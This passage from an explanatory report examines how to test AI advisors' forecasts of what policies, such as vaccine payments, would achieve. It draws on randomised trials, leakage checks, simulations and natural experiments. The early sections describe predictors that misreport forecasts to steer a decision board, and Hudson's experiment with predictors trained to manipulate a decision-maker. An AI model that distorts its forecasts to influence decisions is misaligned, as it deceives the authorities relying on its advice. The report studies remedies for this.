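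The board also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the simplest version, it believes the more favourable prediction for each plan, then chooses the plan that looks best. The table applies this rule to Othman and Sandholm's example, with both predictors correctly giving persuasion a 25% chance.

| First predictor's figure for paying | Second predictor's figure for paying | Plan chosen | First predictor's expected reward |
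|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 50% (true) | Pay | 0 |
| 20% | 50% (true) | Pay | −0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | Persuade | 0 |
| 50% (true) | 20% | Pay | +0.223 |

Two predictors could hide the better plan together, but neither could do it alone, and either would gain by switching to the truth. Exaggerating doesn't help a predictor. If it gave persuasion a 90% chance, persuasion would be chosen, but the predictor would expect to lose 1.19 to an honest rival.

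The general proof has the same structure. It shows that in an equilibrium, where no predictor would gain by changing only its own report, every predictor's expected reward is zero. If a predictor makes some plan look better than the best plan really is, the board will take an overrated plan, and a rival can gain by telling the truth about that plan without changing the board's choice. If a predictor underrates the best plan, a rival can gain by telling the truth about it, which gets that plan chosen. Either gain would contradict the zero expected reward, so in equilibrium every predictor is honest about the best plan and the board takes it. Hudson also proves that competitive rules of this kind are the only symmetric scoring rules that can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

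Competition does less to keep forecasts honest for the plans not chosen. A predictor loses nothing by being honest about these plans, but it may also lose nothing by telling a small lie. A large lie is riskier. Suppose one predictor lies by giving persuasion a 0.1% chance. A rival can then exaggerate that chance to just over 50%, so that the board chooses persuasion. The rival's forecast is also bad, but the first predictor's is so much worse that the rival expects to gain about 1.03. If the first predictor had said 10%, the rival would have lost a little by exaggerating in the same way, so the smaller lie could go unchallenged.

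To get accurate forecasts for several plans, the board can again choose partly at random. If predictors compete, the board needs to randomise only among plans it would accept if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a disastrous one. Hudson also shows how to search a long list of detailed plans, which reduces the problem of vague plans. The board divides the list in two, asks what would happen if it continued the search in each half, and keeps the better half. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 plans.

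The guarantee assumes that all the predictors know the same things. Suppose there are two predictors, one informed and one that knows nothing and gives every plan a 50% chance. The board averages their predictions, a method that also works for two equally informed predictors. If the informed predictor is honest, the board pays, and both predictors expect the same score. If it instead gives paying a 20% chance, the averages are 35% for paying and 37.5% for persuasion, so the board chooses persuasion. The informed predictor then expects to gain 0.131, the same amount it gained by lying when it was alone.

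Hudson tested competition in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions with better forecasts. The training deliberately let predictors learn from how their forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, the predictors became most accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

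In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed more of this behaviour, and removed it faster, than training that simply stopped rewarding it. Hudson suggests the differing forecasts led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. Competition between identical copies did no better than removing the reward.

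### Grading only the error

Boeken and colleagues' remedy of grading only the gap between forecast and outcome also works with several plans, and it removes the advantage of predictable plans.

The difficulty is that the authority sees results, not probabilities. Suppose n similar districts carry out a plan after receiving the same forecast, and a share s of them reach their target. For a forecast f, Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared gap as

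(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance differences between the districts' results and the true probability. If 3 out of 10 districts succeed, a forecast of 25% gets a penalty of −0.021 and a forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.017. An individual penalty can be negative, but on average it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The formula needs at least two results for each plan being graded.

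In Othman and Sandholm's example, this grading removes the advisor's reason to lie but doesn't give it a reason to tell the truth. An honest advisor expects a penalty of zero. An advisor that gives a falsely pessimistic forecast for the payment also expects zero, because the board then chooses persuasion, and the forecast for persuasion is accurate. If every plan has some chance of being chosen, the advisor can expect a penalty of zero only by being honest about all of them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require the board to know the exact probabilities.

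### From paid experts to AI advisors

Chen et al. and Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote mainly about paying human experts, but a developer could use the same formulas as training rewards. Choosing plans at random is easier in training than in government because a bad plan in a simulation harms nobody, though the simulation would still have to model each plan's effects accurately. Rewarding the advisor with a share of the results would turn its training into reinforcement learning on real or simulated outcomes, which the Scientist AI proposal forbids.

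Competition between experts suits AI better than people, because two human experts rarely know the same things, while a developer can run two copies of one model. Boutilier's compensation suits people better, because it depends on knowing what the expert wants. A mayor may know who owns the banquet hall, but developers often can't tell whether training has made a model favor some plans.

As with single forecasts, an AI needs these remedies only if something in its development rewards it for influencing decisions. Choosing advisors by their track records can create such a reward, and Hudson notes that a model might also learn to search for whichever prediction will score best.

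None of these researchers tested a remedy on a language model. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used divided scores to train simulated agents that had to pool their information and choose among options. Hudson's predictors were small neural networks, and Boeken and colleagues tried their estimates on synthetic data. We therefore don't know whether any of the remedies would make a current model more honest about rejected plans.

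An authority can still check an advisor's forecasts for several plans without changing its training. In a randomised trial, researchers carry out every plan being compared, so they can grade every forecast. If they assign the plans without consulting it, the advisor can't improve its score by steering them towards the plan that is easiest to predict.

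## Testing answers against randomised trials

A randomised trial is the cleanest available test of an advisor because it removes most of what can distort an "if" answer. Chance decides who gets the plan, so receiving a payment, for example, isn't evidence of a slump or an outbreak. The participants don't see the forecast, so it can't change what they do. Researchers write down the plan, baseline, outcome and period before they start. The main remaining danger is that the advisor already knows the result.

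### Keeping results out of the forecast

A model whose training data include reports of a trial may remember the result instead of predicting it. Researchers call this *leakage*, and even a faint memory can spoil a test. Suppose an advisor with no memory of the trial would forecast that a payment adds 2 points, and the real gain is 4. If a faint memory of a news story moves the forecast to 3, the error halves, but the squared error falls by 75%, from 4 to 1. Zhang and Stadie derive this pattern for yes-or-no questions in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). Under their assumptions, leakage improves scores most when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. An advisor could therefore score best on the questions that are hardest to forecast without leakage.

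Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge predates the cutoff.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its *cutoff*, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, yet four models scored significantly better on the older half of their questions. Models have the most information about the period around their cutoff, and that information then goes out of date, so their scores fall just as they would with leakage. A safer method is to test each model only on results that became public after its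 cutoff.

### Vivalt's forecasts of economic trials

Vivalt used this method in November 2026. Vivalt started with 100 studies that researchers had registered in advance and kept 39 that had detailed enough plans and whose results first appeared in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into 14,103 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked them for duplicates, unclear wording and wrong units. Neither model received the results. One question was how much certain treatments change the probability that a visitor buys something from a shop. Most questions had no single matching number in the finished papers, and after further checks 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

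Six models then forecast the effects from the study plans, without web access or other tools. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was the end of April 2026, so it answered only the 862 questions from the 21 papers published in May or later.

A result can become public before the paper does. Vivalt therefore searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' CVs and news coverage, and excluded a whole paper if even one result might have come out early. The models also had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers, but recognised some from papers that Vivalt had excluded. The plans could still have revealed results, because researchers can revise a plan after seeing data. Vivalt removed figures such as take-up rates from two of the plans, but can't rule out that results had influenced the wording of others.

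To compare effects on test scores, purchases and incomes, Vivalt divided each by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies between people. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. The table shows the *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between forecast and result, which gives large misses extra weight. All rows cover the same 862 questions.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
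|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (each) | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is 47% below that of always predicting no effect, and 39% below that of predicting the other papers' average. Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because a reported effect differs from the true one by chance. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting each result's squared standard error from the squared forecast error. After this correction, GPT-6 Astra's error on the 538 questions with the necessary data was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting no effect.

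Both benchmarks are easy to beat, since neither uses knowledge of the plan. A harder benchmark is the average result of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome. Vivalt tested this average on an older collection of development trials, where its mean squared error was 0.095, but effects in those trials were larger than in the new sample. After Vivalt scaled them down to match, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from GPT-6 Astra's 0.021 could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

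### What the error means for a vaccine payment

In the Swedish trial, 71.6% of the control group got vaccinated. For a yes-or-no outcome with that rate, the standard deviation is

√(0.716 × 0.284) = 0.45, or 45 percentage points

so an error of 0.053 SD is about 2.4 points. The payment added 4.0 points before adjustment. An advisor that missed by GPT-6 Astra's median error would therefore have forecast a gain of 1.6 or 6.4 points. For the fictional authority's 100,000 residents, those forecasts would imply very different costs.

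| Gain | Extra vaccinations | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points (forecast too low) | 1,600 | 9,150 kronor |
| 4.0 points (trial result) | 4,000 | 3,780 kronor |
| 6.4 points (forecast too high) | 6,400 | 2,440 kronor |

An authority willing to pay 5,000 kronor for an extra vaccination would reject the plan on the low forecast and adopt it on the high one. GPT-6 Astra's average error, 0.098 SD, was larger than its median error. Here, an error of that size would be 4.4 points, which is more than the payment's effect. These figures come from many kinds of trials, so the error for a vaccine payment could be smaller or larger.

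Some of the error would be unavoidable. The Swedish result has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even an advisor that predicted the true effect exactly would miss the published estimate by more than a point about half the time.

### Large misses and repeated questions

If every forecast had missed by exactly 0.053 SD, the mean squared error would have been 0.003, not 0.021. Most of the squared error therefore comes from a minority of large misses, and Vivalt found that a few papers account for many of them. Leaving out any one of the 21 papers keeps GPT-6 Astra's error between 0.018 and 0.022, so no single paper determines the result. Vivalt also removed the best-forecast papers one after another, in case leakage explained their accuracy. Even with 10 of the 21 removed, every model forecast more accurately than the other papers' average did.

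The evidence is narrower than the number of questions suggests, because two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and admissions to US nursing homes, supplied 594 of the 862. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so these two couldn't dominate the mean squared error. But both papers' study plans included findings from a pilot, a small preliminary study. The nursing-home plan, for example, listed racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded to enquiries. On the 251 questions from the 18 papers without pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra's error is 0.023, against 0.044 for predicting no effect, so its advantage doesn't depend on those pilots.

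The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly accurate. For five models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the 80% ranges, but for GPT-5.1 only 65.3% did. Forecasts with wider ranges had larger errors on average, so a wide range can be a reason for an authority to run a trial before it commits money. The ranges can also help it choose what to test. When Vivalt selected the top tenth of forecasts by the upper end of the range instead of the mean, between 21% and 40% of the selections changed. Some plans with modest expected effects therefore had an unusually good chance of a large effect, although some of those ranges may be wide only because the trial was small.

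### Simulated participants in Sweden and Ghana

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from language models on two vaccination trials. One was the Swedish payment trial. The other took place in rural Ghana, where villagers watched a video that gave a health message, offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated, or did neither.

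For each participant, Batistoni and colleagues gave a model a description of the trial, the person's questionnaire answers and the treatment the person received, and asked for the probability that this person would get vaccinated. They then calculated the treatment effect by comparing the simulated people in each group, as in a real trial, instead of asking the models how large it would be. They used GPT-4o as released and four smaller open models with different kinds of extra training. One kind used a *corpus* of 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys. Another used a pilot made up of 20% of the trial's own participants or, in Ghana, 20% of its villages.

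They tested the models on a separate 60% of each trial. In that part of the Swedish trial, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points, slightly more than in the trial as a whole. The table gives the open models' estimates, in percentage points.

| Extra training | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Corpus | 8 | 45 | 20 | −5 |
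| Pilot | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Corpus, then pilot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

Some of the better estimates are probably luck. Without extra training, Qwen3 8B came within a point of the payment's effect, but it also estimated that writing down arguments for vaccination would add 43 points, when the actual effect was 0.5.

GPT-4o estimated 4.2 points for the payment, which is closer to the published result for the whole trial than to the 4.7 in the test sample. The paper may have been in its training data. But training on a paper doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its result, because the OLMo 2 models were trained on the Swedish paper and didn't.

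Training on the pilot made the simulations look realistic. In both trials, more than 80% of the simulated vaccination rates were within chance variation of the real ones. But the estimated effects stayed close to those in the pilot. By chance, payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points in the Swedish pilot, and the models trained on it estimated an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

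Ghana's pilot was even less reliable, with only ten or eleven villages per group. The larger payment lowered vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot but raised it by 11.2 points in the test villages. The models mostly learned which villages, by name, had high vaccination rates, and this helped little with villages they hadn't seen. Predicting no effect for every treatment gave a smaller overall error than using the pilot's estimates.

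An authority could also buy an advisor that predicts very well which individuals will get vaccinated but poorly estimates how much a 200-kronor payment would raise vaccination. In Sweden, the pilot-trained models reduced the Brier score by 15–17% compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. A simple statistical model using four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost exactly as well. Those attitudes help predict who will get vaccinated, but a treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002.

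### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the errors are compared with. The pilot-trained models' typical errors in Sweden, averaged over all five treatments, were 2.3 to 3.0 points, or about 0.05 to 0.07 SD, which would be respectable among Vivalt's results. But the Swedish effects were so small that predicting no effect also gave an error of 2.3 points. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that even someone who knew the true effects could have had an error of up to 3.5 points, because the test sample is noisy. The trial therefore can't show whether these models learned anything about treatments beyond what the pilot contained.

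The yardstick doesn't explain the corpus-trained models' errors, which were 8 to 19 points, or 0.18 to 0.42 SD. These errors came partly from the corpus, which contained only two cash incentives with a measured effect on behaviour. One raised vaccination by one point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by 14, so the models couldn't have learned from these records that money usually helps.

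The studies also used different models. Batistoni and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and open models far smaller than today's leading systems. They also switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning and took each probability from the first word of the answer. Vivalt used much newer models and let most of them reason at length. The oldest model in Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1, did worst, which suggests that capability helps, but the other five had very similar errors.

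The form of the question may matter as much. An advisor asked directly for the effect of paying people 200 kronor can draw on what it has read about small payments and conclude that they usually raise uptake by a few percentage points. A model simulating a participant predicts what one person in one group would do, so it never compares paying with not paying. The effect is then the difference between the two groups' simulated uptake, which is small relative to either figure. If the model puts uptake at 70% without the payment and 80% with it, both figures could look plausible even though the 10-point difference is more than twice the real effect.

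The wording of a treatment can also distort a simulation. For three of the four corpus-trained models, it accounted for 61–72% of the variation in their Swedish predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people did. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) warns that changing the treatment in a prompt can change other features of the imagined situation. For example, a model that reads about a payment might imagine a person who is short of money. The comparison would then be between different people, as if randomisation had failed. According to *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), researchers have found such shifts even when each person's written description stays the same. It also cites a study by Li and Ji of 11 interventions and 59,508 participants, in which prompts that made simulated answers more realistic did not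 reliably make the estimated effects more accurate.

These explanations are hard to separate because Vivalt's study and the vaccination study differ in all these respects. A fairer comparison would use the same unpublished trial for old and new models, and have each model simulate the participants and, separately, forecast the effect directly.

### Where simulation has done better

Simulation can work even with a fairly old model. A team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with almost 120,000 participants, and had GPT-4 predict how different kinds of people would respond. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 effects the experiments measured, including those from studies made public only after its training data ended. The correlation was lower for a second set of very large experiments that each tested many treatments.

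GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at predicting the size of their effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. With the same bias, it would forecast a gain of about 8 points from the Swedish payment. That error might not matter to an authority choosing between two messages that cost the same, but it would matter to one deciding whether a payment is worth 15 million kronor. Halving every forecast would help only if GPT-4 overestimated the new plan's effect by about the same factor as in the old experiments.

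In most of these experiments, people read something and immediately answered questions about it, whereas in the vaccination trials they had to go to a clinic. That may be another reason simulation did better here than in Sweden and Ghana.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested whether simulation also works for group decisions. They gave GPT-4o agents the tasks from three foreign-policy experiments with human participants. One task described possible responses to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Some groups discussed the choice as equals, while others had a leader who heard advice and then decided.

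The treatment pushed human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six group comparisons. By chance alone, at least five of six would match about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Agreement fell to four of six when Zhu and colleagues also compared whether each effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The human results appeared in 2022, before the release of GPT-4o, so the model's training data may have included them.

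The agents failed to predict who would respond most strongly. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 possible differences in how people with different characteristics responded to the treatments. The human and simulated results agreed on 91, all of them cases where neither showed a clear difference. The human data showed six clear differences and the simulation showed eleven, but none appeared in both. If the health authority used this kind of simulation to offer money only to the people most likely to respond, it could choose the wrong people.

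The simulation also added little to real data. Effects estimated from a quarter of the individual-level human results had an average error of about 0.086, and adding the simulated answers reduced it to about 0.085. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulations are useful for choosing which treatments to test on people.

### Human forecasters

Without a trial or an AI, an authority would ask people, who also tend to expect too much. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 human forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists predicted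 no better than simple rules, often did worse, and also overestimated how well interventions work.

GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a milder form of this fault. When the model forecast that one effect would be 0.10 SD larger than another, the real difference averaged about 0.086 SD.

DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident human forecasters were less accurate, so confidence is a poor guide to which forecaster to trust. An AI's stated uncertainty seems more useful, since Vivalt's models made larger errors where they gave wider ranges. The two findings aren't directly comparable, however, because the first compares different people and the second compares a model's answers to different questions.

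Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same trials, so the study can't show that GPT-6 Astra beats the experts an authority might consult. Ashokkumar's team compared GPT-4 with a group of people and found it about as accurate as their combined forecasts. Combining its predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

Past results can improve both kinds of forecast. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the human forecasts, recommends averaging several people's answers, giving more weight to those with good records, and lowering the predicted effects towards realistic values. DellaVigna and Vivalt show that researchers can use forecasts corrected in this way to design more informative experiments. An authority could correct an advisor's forecasts in the same way if it has enough results from similar plans to estimate the correction.

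### Plans unlike the trials

An advisor's good record on trials is the best evidence of how well it will forecast similar plans. Vivalt selected studies with detailed plans and results that matched the questions closely, and longer plans tended to get more accurate forecasts. A question like "What happens if we pay people to get vaccinated?" gives an advisor much less detail. The topics were also fairly familiar, such as tutoring, help for job seekers and payments for healthy behaviour. A model can forecast the effects of another tutoring scheme from the many that researchers have already tested, but it has to reason from less similar cases when nobody has tried the plan.

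Most effects in these trials were small, so always predicting no effect gave a typical error of only about 0.2 SD (the square root of 0.040). Replacing a country's whole health insurance system could have far larger effects, and an advisor that has learned to expect small effects might badly underestimate them.

An advisor could forecast a trial perfectly and still miss the crowded clinics, changed expectations or different management that may come with a full-scale scheme. Trials also cannot show whether an advisor would infer poor uptake from a real authority's plan to pay, because the model reads in the trial protocol that payments were assigned at random.

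Thirty-seven of Vivalt's original 39 studies used some form of randomisation. The other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with US food benefits, by comparing how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy. These two are closer to the decisions governments make, but they are too few to show how well an advisor forecasts the effects of such policies. Even this kind of comparison may be impossible when a policy takes effect across a whole country on the same day, because no similar place is left without it.

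## Checking answers where no trial exists

When a region pays every resident 200 kronor, nobody can see what its uptake would have been that autumn without the money. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. A person, region or country can follow only one course of action at a time, so one of the two outcomes needed to calculate the effect is always missing. A trial gets around this by randomly dividing many people into groups and comparing their averages, but a policy that covers a whole region at once provides only one case.

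Suppose an advisor forecasts 75% uptake with the payment and 70% without it. The authority pays, and 75% of residents come. A second advisor that had forecast 75% and 60% would look equally accurate, although it estimated the payment's effect at 15 percentage points rather than 5. Without a trial, an authority has to rely on partial checks, which catch different kinds of error.

### Grading the branch that happened

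The simplest check is to grade the forecast for the course of action the authority took. Epidemiologists have tried this on a large scale. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated conditions. A typical round had four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 rounds of these projections with what happened.

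A projection can turn out wrong because its conditions never arose or because the modellers misjudged what would follow from them. Only the second is an error in an "if" answer. To isolate such errors, Howerton and colleagues dropped 79 of 400 projected weeks because a variant not included in the scenarios had become dominant by then. For the rest, they picked the scenario whose assumptions came closest to the recorded vaccination coverage and to later estimates of how the variants behaved. Sometimes they had to keep two scenarios, for example because they found no adequate data on how well people complied with restrictions. They ended up with 292 weeks to grade.

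In those weeks, the teams' combined projection was useful but overconfident. Its 95% ranges contained the actual figure about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 41% for a typical single model. It got the direction of the trend right 43% of the time, versus 33% for guessing. But it predicted only 24% of the increases, which are when hospitals most need a warning.

If the models had captured how conditions affect an epidemic, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best. They did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons, and Howerton and colleagues conclude that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A health authority could run the same check by asking for forecasts with and without an outbreak, then seeing whether the forecast for the conditions that arose was more accurate. Howerton and colleagues also suggest rerunning models afterwards with the conditions that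 occurred. The authority could ask the same version of its advisor again, giving it the facts about snow and outbreaks but not the uptake. Any remaining error would then be less likely to come from wrong assumptions about those conditions.

None of this tests the difference between two plans. The hub's projections informed the decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters to most age groups. The relevant quantity for that decision was the gap between the scenarios with and without boosters, which Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess.

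Decision-makers' choices also test an unrepresentative sample of an advisor's forecasts. Suppose uptake in 30 regions is 70% without a payment, and paying would add 4 points in each. The advisor forecasts a gain of 2 points in ten regions, 4 in another ten and 6 in the last ten, so it is right on average. If authorities pay only when the forecast gain is at least 5 points, they test only the forecasts of 6. Uptake in those regions reaches 74% instead of the predicted 76%, so the advisor seems to exaggerate every time. Subtracting 2 points from all its forecast gains to correct for this would make two-thirds of them worse.

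### Comparing answers with natural experiments

In a *natural experiment*, circumstances outside the researchers' control expose some people or periods to a policy and not others. Researchers can estimate the policy's effect by comparing the exposed with the unexposed, and use the estimate to grade an advisor.

In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrective notes to other people's posts. They studied five changes made to the rules for these notes between November 2023 and October 2025, such as paying writers 5 to 50 yuan for an approved note. Forecasters read each announcement and up to 90 days of earlier data. They then predicted whether four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90.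 This made 40 questions.

| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.7% |
| 12 people who knew the system (average) | 50.0% |
| Always answering "rise" | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

The 40 questions amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests. After two of the five changes, three of the four measures rose in both periods, so one good guess about either of those changes could produce six correct answers.

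The answer key is also an estimate. Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity before each change and projected it forward to estimate what would have happened without the change. They counted a rise if actual activity was more than 20% above the projection. They had no comparison group of users who kept the old rules, so they would have counted a surge of notes about a big news story as an effect of the new rules. They acknowledge that their data can't isolate the effects of the policies.

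### How far an answer key can miss

The economist Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 how badly estimates without random assignment can fail. The National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of supervised training to Americans with very poor job prospects, such as men who had been in prison, and assigned places by lot. In the trial, the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and adjusted for differences between them and the trainees, using the standard methods of the time. The new estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. Men in the two main survey samples had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, while the men in the trial had earned about $3,000.

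*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews what economists have learned since. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalysed the men whose earnings in both 1974 and 1975 were on record. The trial had found a gain of $1,794 for these men, and Dehejia and Wahba got close to that figure by comparing trainees only with similar men from the surveys. Imbens and Xu tried a range of newer methods on the same men. After they removed people without a close match, the estimates from one survey clustered around the trial's result. The estimates from the other survey were all negative, whereas the trial showed a gain of $306 for the men who remained. The groups were small, so chance could explain that difference.

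They also ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where none is possible. Training that began after 1975 can't have changed earnings in 1975, and the trial data correctly showed almost no effect. Every method that used the survey data found a large negative effect. This cast doubt on an assumption behind even the methods that had matched the trial, that trainees and similar-looking survey members would have earned the same without training. Without the trial, nobody could have known which estimates to believe. Some natural experiments pass placebo tests. A study of lottery winners in Massachusetts passed tests based on six years of earlier earnings, which makes its estimates more credible.

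A placebo test would help with vaccine payments too. In the slump example, uptake is 59% where authorities pay and 66% where they don't, so the payment seems to reduce uptake. If the slump had already begun, uptake just before the payments would have been 54% and 66%. The money can't have caused a 12-point gap that existed before anyone received it. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives the right effect, −7 − (−12) = 5 points. This method, called *difference in differences*, works only if the gap would have stayed the same without the payment. If the slump began after the first measurement, the placebo test would not detect the problem and the estimate would still be 12 points too low.

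These biases make it hard to grade an advisor. Vivalt could correct for chance errors in the trial results because each came with a standard error. But nobody knows how large the bias in a natural experiment is, so when the advisor's answer differs from the experiment's result, either could be wrong.

Searching records automatically for causes doesn't solve the problem. In *Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data*, Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026) applied fifteen methods to 866 days of UK Covid data to learn which variables influence which. The methods produced substantially different networks, few of which linked people's movements to infections. Petrungaro and Constantinou warn against treating such networks as causal models ready for use in policy.

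An authority might instead ask an AI to design a better study. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the background to published policy studies and asked which method to use, whom to compare and which other factors to account for. It graded each design from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the published one. On 74 studies from 2025, GPT-5.1 scored highest of the single models, at 0.578. Dividing the work among several specialised agents raised its score to 0.665. Working alone, GPT-5.1 picked the right method only 49.3% of the time, while always choosing difference in differences would have been right for 57% of the studies.

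These scores may understate current ability, since the models date from 2025 or earlier and the grading could penalise a sound design that differs from the published one. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a design would produce an accurate estimate.

### Past policies and leaked results

An advisor may do well on past policies because its training data included how they turned out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *parametric leakage* and distinguishes it from *feature leakage*, in which the material supplied with a question contains information from after the forecast date. Parametric leakage is possible for the five Weibo changes, because they and the 90 days after each came before GPT-6 Astra's training data ended in April 2026.

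Limiting a web search to older articles doesn't reliably prevent feature leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a search with a date limit returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. The same paper describes a company that shuts down. Later news reports rarely mention it, so someone writing questions from them will seldom ask about its results for the following year, though a forecaster at the time might well have been asked. Similarly, a tester who collects past vaccine payment schemes from news reports will find the big successes and scandals but miss many schemes that made little difference. An advisor that always forecast large effects could score well on that test but misjudge the authority's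 plan.

Deadlines can leak answers in the same way. Suppose that in December 2026 a tester asks whether each of several payment schemes will end before 2028. The tester knows the answer only for schemes that have already ended, so every question the tester can grade has the answer yes. The paper recommends using only questions that a tester could grade by now whether the answer was yes or no.

Zhang and Stadie go further and estimate how much leakage improves a model's score. They reason that a model's general knowledge fades gradually around its training cutoff, whereas its memory of results stops there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff indicates leakage. If the average Brier score is 0.14 for questions settled just before the cutoff and 0.20 for those settled just after, leakage has improved the score just before the cutoff by about 0.06.

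The method needs many questions that were settled close to the cutoff, and major policies rarely provide them. It can also miss leakage if a result was widely known before its official date.

### Coherence and agreement

An authority can check whether an advisor's answers are consistent on the day it receives them, without waiting for an outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten rules of probability for this. One is the multiplication rule from the earlier example, where a 30% chance that the authority pays and a 60% chance of success if it does gave an 18% chance of both. If an advisor gives the same first two answers but says 25% for both, at least one of its three answers is wrong. They measured the size of such inconsistencies by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

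Models with more consistent answers tended to forecast more accurately. For some consistency rules, including ones about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to fit certain rules, it became more consistent on those rules without becoming more accurate.

An advisor can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the plan. Suppose the true chance that uptake exceeds 75% is 60% with the payment and 40% without it, but the advisor believes that money puts people off.

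| Question | Advisor's answer |
|---|---|
| Will the authority pay? | 30% |
| Will uptake pass 75% if it pays? | 20% |
| Will uptake pass 75% if it doesn't pay? | 40% |
| Will the authority pay and uptake pass 75%? | 6% |
| Will uptake pass 75%? | 34% |

The advisor's answers are consistent, since 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34, but it has the payment's effect backwards. Checking answers against the rules doesn't reveal decision selection bias either, because the misleading figures in the slump example, 59% with payment and 66% without, are also consistent. The earlier test, which asks about last month's slump with and without next month's payment, is a better way to find that mistake.

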